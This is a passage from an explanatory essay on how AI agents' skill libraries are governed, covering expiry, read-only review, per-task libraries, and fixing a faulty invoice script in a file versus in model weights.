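An expiry date takes a skill out of use after a fixed time unless it passes another check. The archiving rule in OpenClaw and Hermes, by contrast, applies only to unused skills. Expiry is most useful when changes in the world make a skill outdated. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill about a code repository can become outdated without causing an error message, so nothing prompts a repair. But the March script would pass its old check at every expiry date, because the flaw was in the check.

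Deleting expired skills instead of retesting them can lose much of the savings from reuse. With the illustrative costs used earlier for LATM, a tool starts to save money at its eleventh use, so a skill used once a month and deleted after three months would never save any.

An operator can also make the library read-only for ordinary episodes, so that only a separate reviewed process can add or change skills. This gives people one place to check changes, but it delays learning. If reviews are monthly and the agent runs 20 episodes a day, it could solve the same problem 600 times before the solution is added to the library.

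A library that lasts for only one task limits errors more strictly. The faulty script would have disappeared in March, after one wrong import. But each new task would start without earlier lessons, and the firm would again have the failed imports of the first invoice example. SAGE's trained agent needed about a third more steps with an empty library. That is a small loss where mistakes are serious, but it would be larger for an agent that depends on local knowledge it can't easily work out again.

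### Correcting a file and correcting weights

In September, correcting `read_invoices` means changing one column name. If the firm had trained the model on past imports, its developers would have to retrain it and check what else had changed. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which turns the knowledge of experienced practitioners into skills, keeps its rules outside the model partly so that operators can update them without retraining.

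Experiments on skills trained into a model's weights suggest that repairing a skill to work with another can damage it. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), repairs improved a model's accuracy when it combined two skills, but largely erased the edited skill. Of 72 trained skills for handling digits, 70 would have passed a test on their own, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model used both in one call. The paper presents this as a reason to test text and code libraries for the same problem, not as evidence that they have it. A library of 155 skills has 23,870 ordered pairs, too many to test by hand. Dependency records would reduce the testing needed after a correction because they show which skills run together.

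Zhou and colleagues describe skills as only partly inspectable, and even a readable file doesn't help if nobody reads it. The wrong column name was visible in `read_invoices` for six months. A wrong habit in the weights might have disappeared when the old model was replaced in June, but the script remained. The advantage of a file is that once someone finds the error, they can remove it and keep everything else the agent has learned.
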